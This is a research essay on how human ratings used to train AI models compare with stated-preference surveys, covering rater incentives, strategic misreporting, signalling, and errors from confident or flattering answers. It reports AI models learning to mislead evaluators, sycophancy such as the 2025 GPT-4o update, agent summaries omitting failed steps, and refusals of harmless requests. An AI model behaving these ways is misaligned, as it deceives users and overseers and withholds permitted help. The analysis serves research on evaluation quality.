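In OpenAI's 2022 project, raters clearly served as an extension of the researchers, who wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". By that standard, a rater who ignored a personal liking for one output and followed the guidelines was doing the job properly. Selecting raters who agreed with the researchers made sense for the same reason.

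Coyne considers agreement a suitable check when raters judge facts, because it suggests they have found the same answer. But paying raters for agreement can undermine that check by encouraging them to copy each other. If nine raters are each right 70 percent of the time and judge independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If eight of them copy the ninth, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, even though all nine agree.

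Agreement is a poor test of raters who are supposed to represent the public, because members of the public disagree with each other. A developer who removes unusual raters, or pays them to conform, loses the minority views that a representative sample should include. Coyne argues that raters can't hold independent authority if the developer chooses them because they share its opinions. A company that did this and described the results as the public's preferences would be avoiding responsibility for its own choices.

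Developers often don't tell raters which role they have. OpenAI's instructions asked them to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that a rater could apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. Raters who agreed about everything in two answers might still choose differently for this reason alone. More specific questions would help, such as "Which best fits company policy?" for extension or "Given what you know, is this true?" for evidence.

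The wording won't help much if the pay rewards something else. If the bonus depends on matching colleagues, a rater asked for a personal opinion still loses money by giving one that differs from theirs. Some raters may also misreport to steer the model, whatever the pay. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing the role for each. A developer could then use test items for questions about accuracy, which have right answers. For questions about tone, it could pay a flat rate and check only for consistency, so that the rater who prefers A loses no money by choosing it.

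## Is there really no public good, and can a rater gain by answering falsely?

People who answer surveys about public goods sometimes have a reason to lie, because their answers may help decide what everyone gets. Ratings of AI outputs also help shape a shared good, since the trained model may serve millions of people. One comparison among many thousands has almost no effect on the model, so a rater seems to have no reason to lie about it. But in theory, a rater who supplies much of the data, or a group that works together, can gain by answering falsely. There is little evidence on how often raters do this.

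### Why people might lie about a public good

A public good such as clean air benefits everyone in a city, and one person's breathing leaves no less for anyone else. People can therefore free ride, enjoying the good while others pay. The economist Paul Samuelson warned in 1954 that if governments relied on questionnaires about public goods, people would answer in their selfish interest (Carson and Groves, 2010, *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*).

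Which false answer benefits a person most depends on how the money will be collected. Suppose a new park is worth $20 to someone. If the city will charge each household whatever it says the park is worth, that person does best to name a small sum and hope other people's answers are enough to get the park built. If a charity asks how much people would donate, the same person does best to name a large sum and then give little or nothing.

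Carson and Groves use the second case to argue that "hypothetical bias" is ill-defined. A person who values the park at $20 might tell the charity $30 and later give $5. Economists would usually report that the survey overstated the real payment sixfold, but that ratio combines a $10 exaggeration in the survey with a $15 shortfall in the donation from free riding.

### When an answer has consequences

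Carson and Groves argue that ordinary economic reasoning applies when a question is consequential, so people should give whatever answer serves them best, whether or not it is truthful. A question is inconsequential if respondents see no chance of influencing the decision or don't care how it turns out. Every answer then serves them equally well, so economic theory makes no prediction about whether they will answer truthfully.

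For a yes-or-no vote on one project, the reasoning comes down to a single product:

gain from a false answer = (change in the project's chance of going ahead) × (value of having the project − value of not having it)

Someone who wants the project at the stated price lowers its chance by falsely answering no, and someone who doesn't want it raises its chance by falsely answering yes, so both can expect to lose by lying. This holds only if the authorities can make everyone pay, a yes never reduces the project's chance, and the vote affects nothing else. If the answer can't change the outcome, lying brings neither gain nor loss.

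Results from North Scituate, a Rhode Island village considering a public water supply, support the theory. A village committee surveyed residents before anyone had scheduled a vote, and 48 percent of those asked about a cost of $250 a quarter were in favour. In the binding referendum that followed, 46 percent voted yes at that price. The difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence covers only one village and one price, but it comes from a real decision rather than a laboratory experiment.

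*Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2012) collects experiments that varied the chance that a vote would count. In two of them, visitors to a sports card show in Arizona voted on whether everyone in the room should pay a fixed price and receive an old ticket stub from a famous game. Some groups knew that the majority vote would be binding, others that a coin toss or die roll would determine afterwards whether the vote counted, and others that no money would change hands.

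| Price and type of ticket | Yes votes when the vote was binding | With a 50% chance of being binding | With a 20% chance | Purely hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, football | 33% | 32% | Not tested | 84% |
| $10, football | 19% | 20% | Not tested | 75% |
| $10, baseball | 46% | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Between 50 and 96 people voted in each condition. People voted roughly the same way when they had a one-in-five chance of having to pay as when payment was certain, but support was considerably higher when there was no chance of paying. Another experiment that Poe and Vossler describe is closer to how developers use ratings. Students voted on paying for a campus recycling bin, and some knew only that the organisers would treat their votes as advice. Their willingness to pay did not differ statistically from that of students whose vote was binding, while students in a purely hypothetical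 vote stated roughly twice as much.

### Trees in Quebec

Beliefs about influence also mattered in a choice experiment on a real public good. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, asked 220 people in Quebec to vote on 12 projects for planting rows of trees on farmland. The projects differed in length, width, location and cost. Three of the four groups could end up paying for a project, and the researchers did plant trees as a result. The fourth paid nothing but knew that a government agency would see the results.

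For a windbreak 600 metres long and three rows wide, average willingness to pay was 45 Canadian dollars in one of the paying groups and 60 in the group that didn't pay, a difference of 32 percent. Vossler and colleagues also asked people how far they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. When they kept only the members of the non-paying group who expected their choices to have more than a weak influence, the difference from the paying groups was no longer statistically significant.

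This is encouraging for surveys but not conclusive. Only 30 of the 55 people in the fourth group expected that much influence, and a comparison with so few people could miss a moderate bias. Nobody assigned the beliefs at random, so people who trusted the government to listen may also have differed from the others in other ways.

The people who didn't pay also overstated the value of extra length and extra width, which goes against the finding from steaks and salmon that hypothetical choices inflate total values more than marginal ones. But the stated values of length, width and a riverside location were all higher by broadly similar proportions, about 40 to 65 percent. That pattern would arise if people cared less about an imaginary cost. If that is the cause, the bias would not change a choice between two AI outputs that have no price.

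Few people tried to vote strategically. In the fourth group, only 1 of 55 people reported changing a vote because of how others might vote. Among people who might have to pay but didn't know how the researchers would choose a project, 13 of 52 did. Vossler and colleagues suspect that most people can't work out how to gain by lying when the decision process is complicated and opaque. They warn that this may not hold for hotly debated topics, where people have entrenched political views or distrust the policymakers.

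### One rating among many

Training a reward model is at least as opaque as government policy on trees, and a single pairwise comparison has much less influence than a vote in a small room. In the earlier example of a bonus for agreeing with colleagues, a rater earned 4 cents more by giving the popular answer. If one answer changes the chance of a model adopting some behaviour by 1 in 100,000, that behaviour would have to be worth more than $4,000 to the rater to outweigh the 4 cents.

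For most raters, then, a single comparison is nearly inconsequential, and Carson and Groves's theory doesn't predict how they will answer. Pay, employers' checks, habit and a wish to do the job well could all matter more than any effect on the model. Carson and Groves dismiss most laboratory tests of hypothetical bias because the tests compare real payments with inconsequential questions, while real surveys usually have some influence. That objection is weaker for ratings. If raters feel their answers decide nothing, the purely hypothetical votes on ticket stubs may be a better guide to their state of mind than the Rhode Island survey.

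We still don't know how small a chance must be before people treat it as zero. The lowest chance in the ticket experiments was 20 percent, thousands of times higher than the one in this example.

### A model's behaviour is shared

The calculation changes if raters care about other people. Suppose the model will have 10 million users and the better behaviour is worth one cent to each. The behaviour is worth $100,000 in total, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of securing it is worth $1, or 25 times the bonus. One answer is less likely to matter in a larger dataset, but the number of people affected can be very large.

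A chatbot isn't a pure public good, because its developer can exclude people who don't pay. But its users share its general behaviour, so if the developer trains the model to refuse more medical questions, they all get more refusals. For this reason, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that training such a system is a problem of social choice, meaning that someone must decide how to combine conflicting preferences. The argument is weaker for features that users can adjust, such as tone.

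If the model is a shared good, careful rating contributes to it. The rater spends time checking an answer, and almost all the benefit goes to other people. A rater would then free ride by working carelessly, not by making false statements about money.

There is some evidence that responsibility matters to people who train an algorithm. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*) had participants make 30 choices about dividing money with another person. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a final division that set half of everyone's earnings. People chose more selfishly when the algorithm also learned from 99 others than when it learned only from their own choices. Weaker financial incentives don't seem to explain this, because people whose choices alone trained an algorithm for strangers were about as generous as those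 whose choices alone trained their own algorithm. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that sharing responsibility gives people an excuse to be selfish.

Participants in that experiment earned money by choosing selfishly, but raters usually earn nothing by picking the worse of two AI outputs. The nearest equivalent for a rater is saving effort. A developer could test whether raters do this by telling some that they are one of five and others that they are one of thousands, then comparing how many planted errors each group finds.

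### How a false answer can pay

Carson and Groves point out that people usually lose the incentive to be truthful when a question has more than two options, because the best answer then depends on what others will choose. A rater sees only two outputs at a time, but the reward model combines the comparisons to score many outputs, so the rater can lose the incentive to be truthful in the same way.

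An invented example shows how. Five raters compare every pair of three possible answers to a prompt. Three of them think A is best, B second and C worst. The other two think B is best, A second and C worst. Since standard RLHF behaves like a Borda count, the score depends on how many comparisons each answer wins:

| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
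| B's two supporters falsely choose C over A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The two raters get their favourite answer by claiming that a bad answer is better than the favourite's main rival. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews research that formally shows this incentive exists, and concludes that developers should choose sampling and aggregation methods that resist manipulation.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a method that tries to maximize average satisfaction among raters with differing preferences. They show that, in the worst case, one rater who answers strategically can make the resulting model almost worthless to the group.

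The rater does this by faking a strong preference that nobody has. Suppose that nine out of ten raters value model X at 1 and model Y at 0, while the tenth values X at 0 and Y at 1. The totals are 9 for X and 1 for Y. Model Y uses British spelling, which no one cares about. If the tenth rater always chooses the answer with British spelling, whatever else it contains, the method may assign that spelling a value of 10 for them. Y's total then rises to 11 and it wins, although its true total is still 1.

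A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method gives the group only 1/k of the satisfaction it would get from the best model, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses a 1970s theorem about voting rules. The theorem implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or only choose between two fixed options.

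Following one rater can lead to a very bad choice. Suppose the chosen rater values Y at 1 and X at 0.99, while nine others value X at 1 and Y at 0. The method picks Y, which has a total value of 1, although X has a total value of 9.99.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- Each rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features of the answers.
- Each rater judges a set of comparisons fixed in advance.
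- A dishonest rater answers as someone with different preferences would, rather than flipping individual answers after making them.
- Raters care about how the final model behaves, and nothing in the theory pays them for particular answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by also assuming that a model can combine any level of one feature with any level of the others. In the example, developers could then give model X British spelling too. The method estimates each rater's weights separately, then takes the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation errors. If five raters' weights on formality are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the median and the mean are 3. If the last rater claims 50 instead, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 3.

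The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can let a rater gain by answering falsely. The limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons the rater makes. All else equal, it would be about 15 times smaller for the raters in Whitfill and Slocum's project, who made over 5,000 judgments each, than for PRISM participants, who made about 21. The developer also has to know which answers came from the same person.

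### How likely the worst case is

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a milder conclusion about ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's choices. In their model, the trained system answers each question as if it had picked a rater at random and followed that person's choice. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, none of them can gain by lying, but if their choices are partly random, they can gain by exaggerating. For example, someone who would normally choose A 73 percent of the time does better by choosing it every time.

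That is mildly dishonest, since the rater still picks the answer they like more. But it hides how strong the preference is, so people with a slight preference count as much as people with a strong one. The result also depends on the system imitating the spread of raters' choices. If the developer trains the system hard towards the single highest-scoring answer, it behaves more like the Borda example, and raters can gain by answering falsely.

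Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot choices came from 2,387 raters. The researchers calculated that a strategyproof method, equivalent to letting a random person decide each question, would lose only a limited share of the best achievable satisfaction. The loss is largest when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, and that pattern did not appear in these data. The calculation doesn't show whether any of the raters lied.

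### Who has both the motive and the power

A rater can gain by steering a model only if they care how it behaves, have enough influence to change it, and know which false answers would help. The table gives likely answers for four settings, inferred from how each setting works rather than from measurements of raters' behaviour.

| Setting | Does the rater care how the model behaves? | Can the rater change it? |
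|---|---|---|
| Anonymous crowd work | Usually less than about pay | Hardly, if thousands share the work; perhaps, if there are only a few raters |
| Feedback from app users | Often, because they use the model | Hardly, when acting alone |
| Public leaderboards | Yes, if they have a stake in one of the models | Only with many votes, or when two models are nearly tied |
| Organised groups | Yes, since that is why they organise | Possibly, especially on topics that few others rate |

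Anonymous crowd work fits the theory of Kleine Buening and colleagues least well. As Coyne explains, OpenAI's 2022 project chose raters partly because they agreed with its researchers, so someone who openly pursued other aims would probably not have been hired. But a small workforce can give each person a lot of influence. Each of Whitfill and Slocum's five raters supplied about a fifth of the data on average, compared with less than a tenth of a percent for each PRISM participant.

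App users are harder to screen. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. This should help filter out careless users, but it would be less effective against someone who answers honestly about recipes and falsely about an election.

A leaderboard ranks models by visitors' votes, so it resembles an election more than a survey. An employee of a company with a model on the leaderboard has a clear motive to vote for that model. Unlike a rater trying to shape a reward model, they don't need to work out a complicated lie. Hiding the models' names makes this harder unless the voter can recognise the model by its style.

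A group can have far more influence on a narrow topic than on the dataset as a whole. Fifty people would be under 4 percent of PRISM's participants, but they would be half the raters if only 100 people rated answers about a particular border dispute. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing raters with highly inconsistent answers changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. They were studying unstable opinions rather than strategic answers, but the result suggests that many verdicts on harm are close enough for some of the raters to change them.

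Klockmann and colleagues describe how users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Tay learned from racist messages on Twitter and began posting inflammatory messages of its own, until Microsoft withdrew it. The case shows that some people will exploit a system that learns from them. But Tay learned from conversations, not ratings, so the case doesn't show how easily false ratings could corrupt a reward model.

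### Answering to feel good or look good

People can also gain from the act of answering falsely. A false answer can give them a warm glow, even in private, or make them look good if they have an audience, such as an interviewer or an employer. Neither motive depends on changing the outcome, so both can affect answers that have no other consequences.

*Unraveling hypothetical bias in discrete choice experiments* compared what grocery shoppers said they would choose with what they really chose. When researchers asked shoppers directly about their own choices, some of the difference came from signalling, or trying to look good. Signalling affected public attributes, which matter to people other than the buyer, as a product's effect on the environment might. Misjudging one's own or other people's values also caused bias, in both public and private attributes.

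If the same holds for ratings, these motives should matter little when a rater compares two spreadsheet formulas, because neither choice supports a good cause or makes the rater look kinder. The motives could matter more when raters judge harm, politeness or politics. A rater might privately enjoy a joke about a politician but choose the polite refusal, because it seems the more respectable answer to give an employer.

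A forced choice doesn't remove this bias. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the joke, but a quarter of those raters choose the refusal to look good. The refusal then wins with 55 percent of the votes. The reward model may learn from many such pairs that people like refusals, and the trained system may then refuse harmless requests.

Knowing that an AI will learn from one's choices may strengthen such motives. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and, if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People behaved differently when they knew their decisions would train an AI, and were willing to give up money to reject unfair offers. However, in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from WashU, the researchers' university,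 Kool says that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences and may just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfairness.

This doesn't contradict the finding that people were more selfish when an algorithm learned from many others, because Treiman and colleagues compared people who were training an AI with people who weren't, while Klockmann and colleagues varied how much of the training depended on each person. Both experiments involved real money, though. A rater gives up no money by choosing the kinder answer, so sharing responsibility with thousands of others may do little to discourage that choice.

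The grocery study also asked people about other shoppers' choices instead of their own, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. A developer could ask some raters which answer they prefer and others which answer they think most people would privately prefer. If raters are trying to look good, the two groups' choices should differ more for political jokes than for spreadsheet formulas. But raters may also misjudge what others want, as the shoppers did. A more direct test would be to assure a random half of the raters that nobody can connect their ratings to them, and see whether they choose the joke more often than the other half.

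## Does being able to read the output make the judgment well informed?

A rater can read both AI outputs before choosing, while a survey respondent has to imagine a programme from a description. Reading the output should remove errors that come from vague or unbelievable descriptions. But raters often can't tell from how an answer sounds and what it covers whether it is true or whether its advice will work. In experiments, people have rated confident or flattering answers highly even when they were wrong or unhelpful. Asking people again once they know the outcome exposes some of these mistakes, but the outcome may never become clear.

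### What raters can see

Even after the long briefing in the Alaska survey, respondents could picture the escort ships differently from one another or doubt that the programme would work. Two raters who disagree about a goldfish poem have still read the same poem, and they don't have to judge whether it will be delivered.

Raters use what they can see. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, included some pairs in which one answer belonged to a different prompt, and raters rated that answer lower more than 97 percent of the time. They also agreed closely about whether an answer refused a reasonable request, with a score of 0.94 where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower, at 0.64, about factual errors, which take more work to check.

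The text doesn't contain everything a rater needs, though. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes from people who asked their own questions and chose between two answers from AI systems with web search. They point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. Three experts judged 100 of these pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the original user 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random choices. Differences in taste explain some of the disagreement, but hired raters often judge answers to other people's questions.

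### What people see, learn later or never find out

Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. A search quality, such as the colour of a shirt, is visible before purchase. An experience quality, such as the taste of a restaurant meal, becomes clear only with use. A credence quality is one most buyers can't judge even afterwards, such as whether a car needed the part a mechanic replaced.

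An AI answer can have all three. Suppose someone with a sore knee asks a chatbot for help. The reply is friendly and neatly laid out, recommends daily exercises, and cites a trial in which they halved the risk of later surgery.

| Quality of the answer | Type | When the person who asked can judge it | When a hired rater can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its tone, length and layout | Search | On reading it | On reading it |
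| Whether the exercises ease the pain | Experience | After a few weeks, roughly | Never, unless someone reports back |
| Whether they reduce the risk of surgery | Credence | Probably never | Only with expertise, or by checking the trial |

A person who avoids surgery can't tell whether the exercises prevented it. The rater knows even less, because they never try the exercises and so can't judge the experience quality or the credence quality. But these categories depend on who is judging and what tools they have. A physiotherapist might see immediately that one of the exercises is risky, and anyone who looks up the trial can at least check that it exists.

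Hidden qualities can make the worse answer win even if every rater is honest and careful. Suppose answer A is friendlier than answer B by one unit, but includes an exercise that would aggravate the injury, which lowers its value by two units. Raters who notice the problem see B as better by one unit, so 73 percent of them choose it. Raters who miss the problem see A as better by one unit, so only 27 percent of them choose B. If 30 percent of raters notice, B gets 41 percent of the votes. B wins only if more than half of the raters notice. A reward model trained on the 41 percent result would score A about 0.4 units above B, when it should score A one unit below. Hiring more raters of the same kind would make the wrong result more certain.

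### Confident wording hides mistakes

Hosking and colleagues tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers, who did not see those instructions, to mark errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, but the crowdworkers marked more in the cautious ones.

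The researchers' own count is an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that it was not strictly unbiased. But other results from the project also suggest that overall impressions affect judgments of accuracy. Crowdworkers marked an answer as less factual when it belonged to a different prompt, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. This fits Kahneman and colleagues' view that a general attitude influences the answer to every specific question.

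Factual errors also had little effect on overall scores. Another group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. An unnecessary refusal lowered the score most, while a factual error lowered it much less. Assertiveness and overall quality correlated at .68, but this doesn't show whether confident wording raised the scores or better answers sounded more confident.

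Length can have a similar effect to confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people overestimated the accuracy of AI answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The adjustment gave readers a visible sign of how accurate an answer was likely to be, but it depends on the model's confidence being a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

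Medical advice is largely a credence quality for people without medical training. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions from a telemedicine website. Four doctors judged the accuracy of each AI answer. Across three experiments, 300 people then read a selection of these answers and of doctors' replies from the website. They rated the less accurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies, and said they would be likely to follow the AI advice.

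Participants had some ability to detect quality, since they rated the more accurate AI answers above the doctors' replies. Some of the less accurate answers may also not have been badly wrong, because this group included answers that the doctors mostly marked "maybe". The AI may have benefited from giving answers that were easier to understand, though that doesn't make an answer correct. Participants rated how well they understood each reply from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.53 for the more accurate AI answers, 4.56 for the less accurate ones and 4.32 for the doctors' replies.

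### Flattery is pleasant to read

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how sycophancy affects people who want advice about a conflict. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most outside readers had thought the person asking for advice was wrong, then read an AI response that sided with either that person or the outside readers. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

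| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the other | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

In this case, readers can see the sympathy but may not notice what the response leaves out. The sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do and didn't check whether they apologised. As with stated payments, their actions may differ.

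Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one AI model. They instructed one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-focused version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6 percent, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 percent. About 400 people either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-focused version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

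That doesn't prove people preferred false answers. The accuracy figures came from factual questions, but participants discussed matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, or worked on their emails. They may have disliked being contradicted. The final emails were of similar quality whichever version people used, so worse results don't explain the lower ratings for the accuracy-focused version.

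More flattery doesn't always bring higher ratings. Naveed and Fain found that neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a great deal. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested critical to extremely flattering responses to personal and workplace conflicts. In most situations, people found the two most flattering levels less warm than milder support, but in personal relationship conflicts, the most extreme flattery made responses seem warmer again. Readers can apparently recognize obvious flattery, so mild flattery that they mistake for good judgment may be the harder problem for developers.

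A case at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to notice this in users' ratings. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response.

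OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the problem came from the clicks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, the company said it had overemphasized short-term feedback. A compliment may be welcome in one conversation but irritating or harmful after fifty. How an assistant's personality affects users over many conversations is therefore an experience quality, which a click after one reply can't measure.

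### Rating again after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people give different ratings once they know how things turned out. They trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given straight after a conversation and another on ratings given after the shopper had learned something about the result. An AI model simulated the shoppers, the results and the ratings during training, but 200 real people then tried the finished chatbots.

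Each participant had to find a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The features were hidden, so participants had to ask the chatbot about them. They decided whether to buy anything and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their product had the required feature, and participants rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

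| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. By that measure, shoppers who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would on average have done better by buying nothing. They could not tell this at the time, since they rated the two chatbots almost equally before learning the outcome. Their first ratings of the worse chatbot had no significant correlation with how much it benefited them.

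The experiment favoured delayed ratings because the researchers told buyers whether the product had the feature. People rarely get such a clear result after asking for advice. If their knee stops hurting, for example, the advice may not be the reason. The buyers in the experiment also didn't spend their own money, so real buyers might have asked more questions before trusting the chatbot.

Delay helps less when people never discover the mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. An AI classifier flagged those in which Claude might have distorted the user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or dictating a message to a partner. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

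When there were signs that the distortion had really happened, ratings were much lower than average if users had acted or made value judgments against their own values, but higher than average if they had come to believe something false. The low ratings are partly a product of the method, because the classifier often identified such actions from users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. The high ratings for false beliefs, however, are what one would expect of a credence quality, since a user who still holds the false belief has no reason to complain.

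### Do experts, more time and better tools help?

A reader can count citations at a glance but has to open them to see whether they support the text. Miroyan and colleagues had an AI system check the citations in about 800 of their conversations. In the Bradley–Terry formula, supporting citations were associated with an increase of 0.285 in an answer's score on a normalised scale, and irrelevant ones with an increase of 0.273. Users seemed to reward citations almost equally whether or not they supported the text. This is only a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to users for other reasons.

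Researchers judging answers about scientific literature seem to be more careful. *SciArena* (2025) reports that they preferred relevant and correctly placed citations. They also favoured long answers less than *Search Arena* users did, with a length effect of 0.141 compared with 0.334. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 *SciArena* comparisons and 169 from another project. In the *SciArena* set, answers with considerably more citations than their rivals were 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while those that cited a wider range of sources were 1.8 points more likely to win.

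These results suggest that expertise helps, but the experts also asked different kinds of questions on a different website. In the smaller project, raters penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. Anyone can spot a missing reference without opening a source, so that result doesn't show that the raters checked any claims. A better test would give experts and non-experts the same answers, with the same planted false citations, and record which sources each group opened.

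People can also miss mistakes in an answer they have the means to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people extra for correct judgments of AI outputs. Some had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, with the passage in front of them. Others, all experienced programmers, had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it and write their own tests. The researchers compared outputs from the same models before and after RLHF, which barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

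| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programmers put slightly more effort into checking the programs produced after RLHF, spending 558 seconds on average compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the programmers wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, while the pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent. The models were small even for 2024, and the programming reward deliberately relied on just two simple tests, so the figures may not apply to current systems. The results still show that people can run a program and misjudge it.

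More time should help if people know how to use it. The correct answers for the reading questions came from groups of three to five people without a time limit, so the information needed to judge them was available. But *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found almost no correlation (.10) between how long people spent checking a claim and whether they judged it correctly. People may spend longer on harder claims, which could hide a real benefit of extra time. Participants' average confidence was above 60 percent even when they were wrong.

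The same paper found that explanations from a language model helped people check claims unless the explanations were wrong but convincing. A person given an explanation has to judge both it and the original output, and an error in the explanation can hide an error in the output. Passages retrieved from other sources avoid that problem, but people still have to read them and decide whether they are relevant.

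AI judges can replace human raters, but they also need access to the evidence. Hou and colleagues asked four AI models to judge the *SciArena* answers without opening the sources. All four favoured a wide range of citations, by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the researchers who rated the answers. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had previously identified programs from a model deliberately trained to plant flaws almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in their experiment.

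### When the output is too long to inspect

AI systems now also work as agents, which carry out long tasks such as changing a large body of code or searching hundreds of documents. A rater can't read all of that work in ten minutes. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one of 40 steps, a rater who checks five steps at random has a 1 in 8 chance of finding it.

The rater will probably rely on the agent's own summary of what it did, and so will again be judging a description, which is the problem that reading the output was supposed to solve. This is worse than a survey in one respect, because the Alaska interviewers gave people reasons to vote against the programme, whereas an agent's summary comes from the system being judged. If developers train that system on the ratings, a summary that omits a failed step may score higher than one that reports it.

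Some long tasks are still easy to check. A developer can run thousands of automatic tests on software, or compare an agent's accounts with a bank statement. The developer could then show raters the test results alongside the summary, or wait to see whether the software works in use. Checking is harder when the result is a legal strategy or a review of medical research, because nobody has a complete set of tests and the consequences may take years to appear.

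### Which errors should shrink and which should grow

People rating short AI outputs probably misunderstand what is on offer less often than people answering valuation surveys, and probably have fewer doubts about whether they will get it. But they probably make more errors that favour visible qualities over hidden ones. Survey researchers can describe things in a neutral tone, but the tone of an AI answer is part of what raters judge, so they may score a confident, warm answer highly despite mistakes they don't see. This should matter little for a poem, where nearly everything of value is on the page, and much more for advice about a drug dose.

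A developer could measure the effect of a confident tone by planting the same mistake in a confident answer and a cautious one, then asking raters to compare each with a correct answer. Half of the raters would also get a source with the relevant passage marked. If the confident answer beats the correct one more often than the cautious answer does, and the marked passage removes that advantage, the raters cared about accuracy but couldn't tell which answer was accurate without the source. If the advantage remains, better information won't be enough, because raters either prefer the confident answer despite its mistake or don't use the source.

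## Do many small judgments teach raters or tire them?

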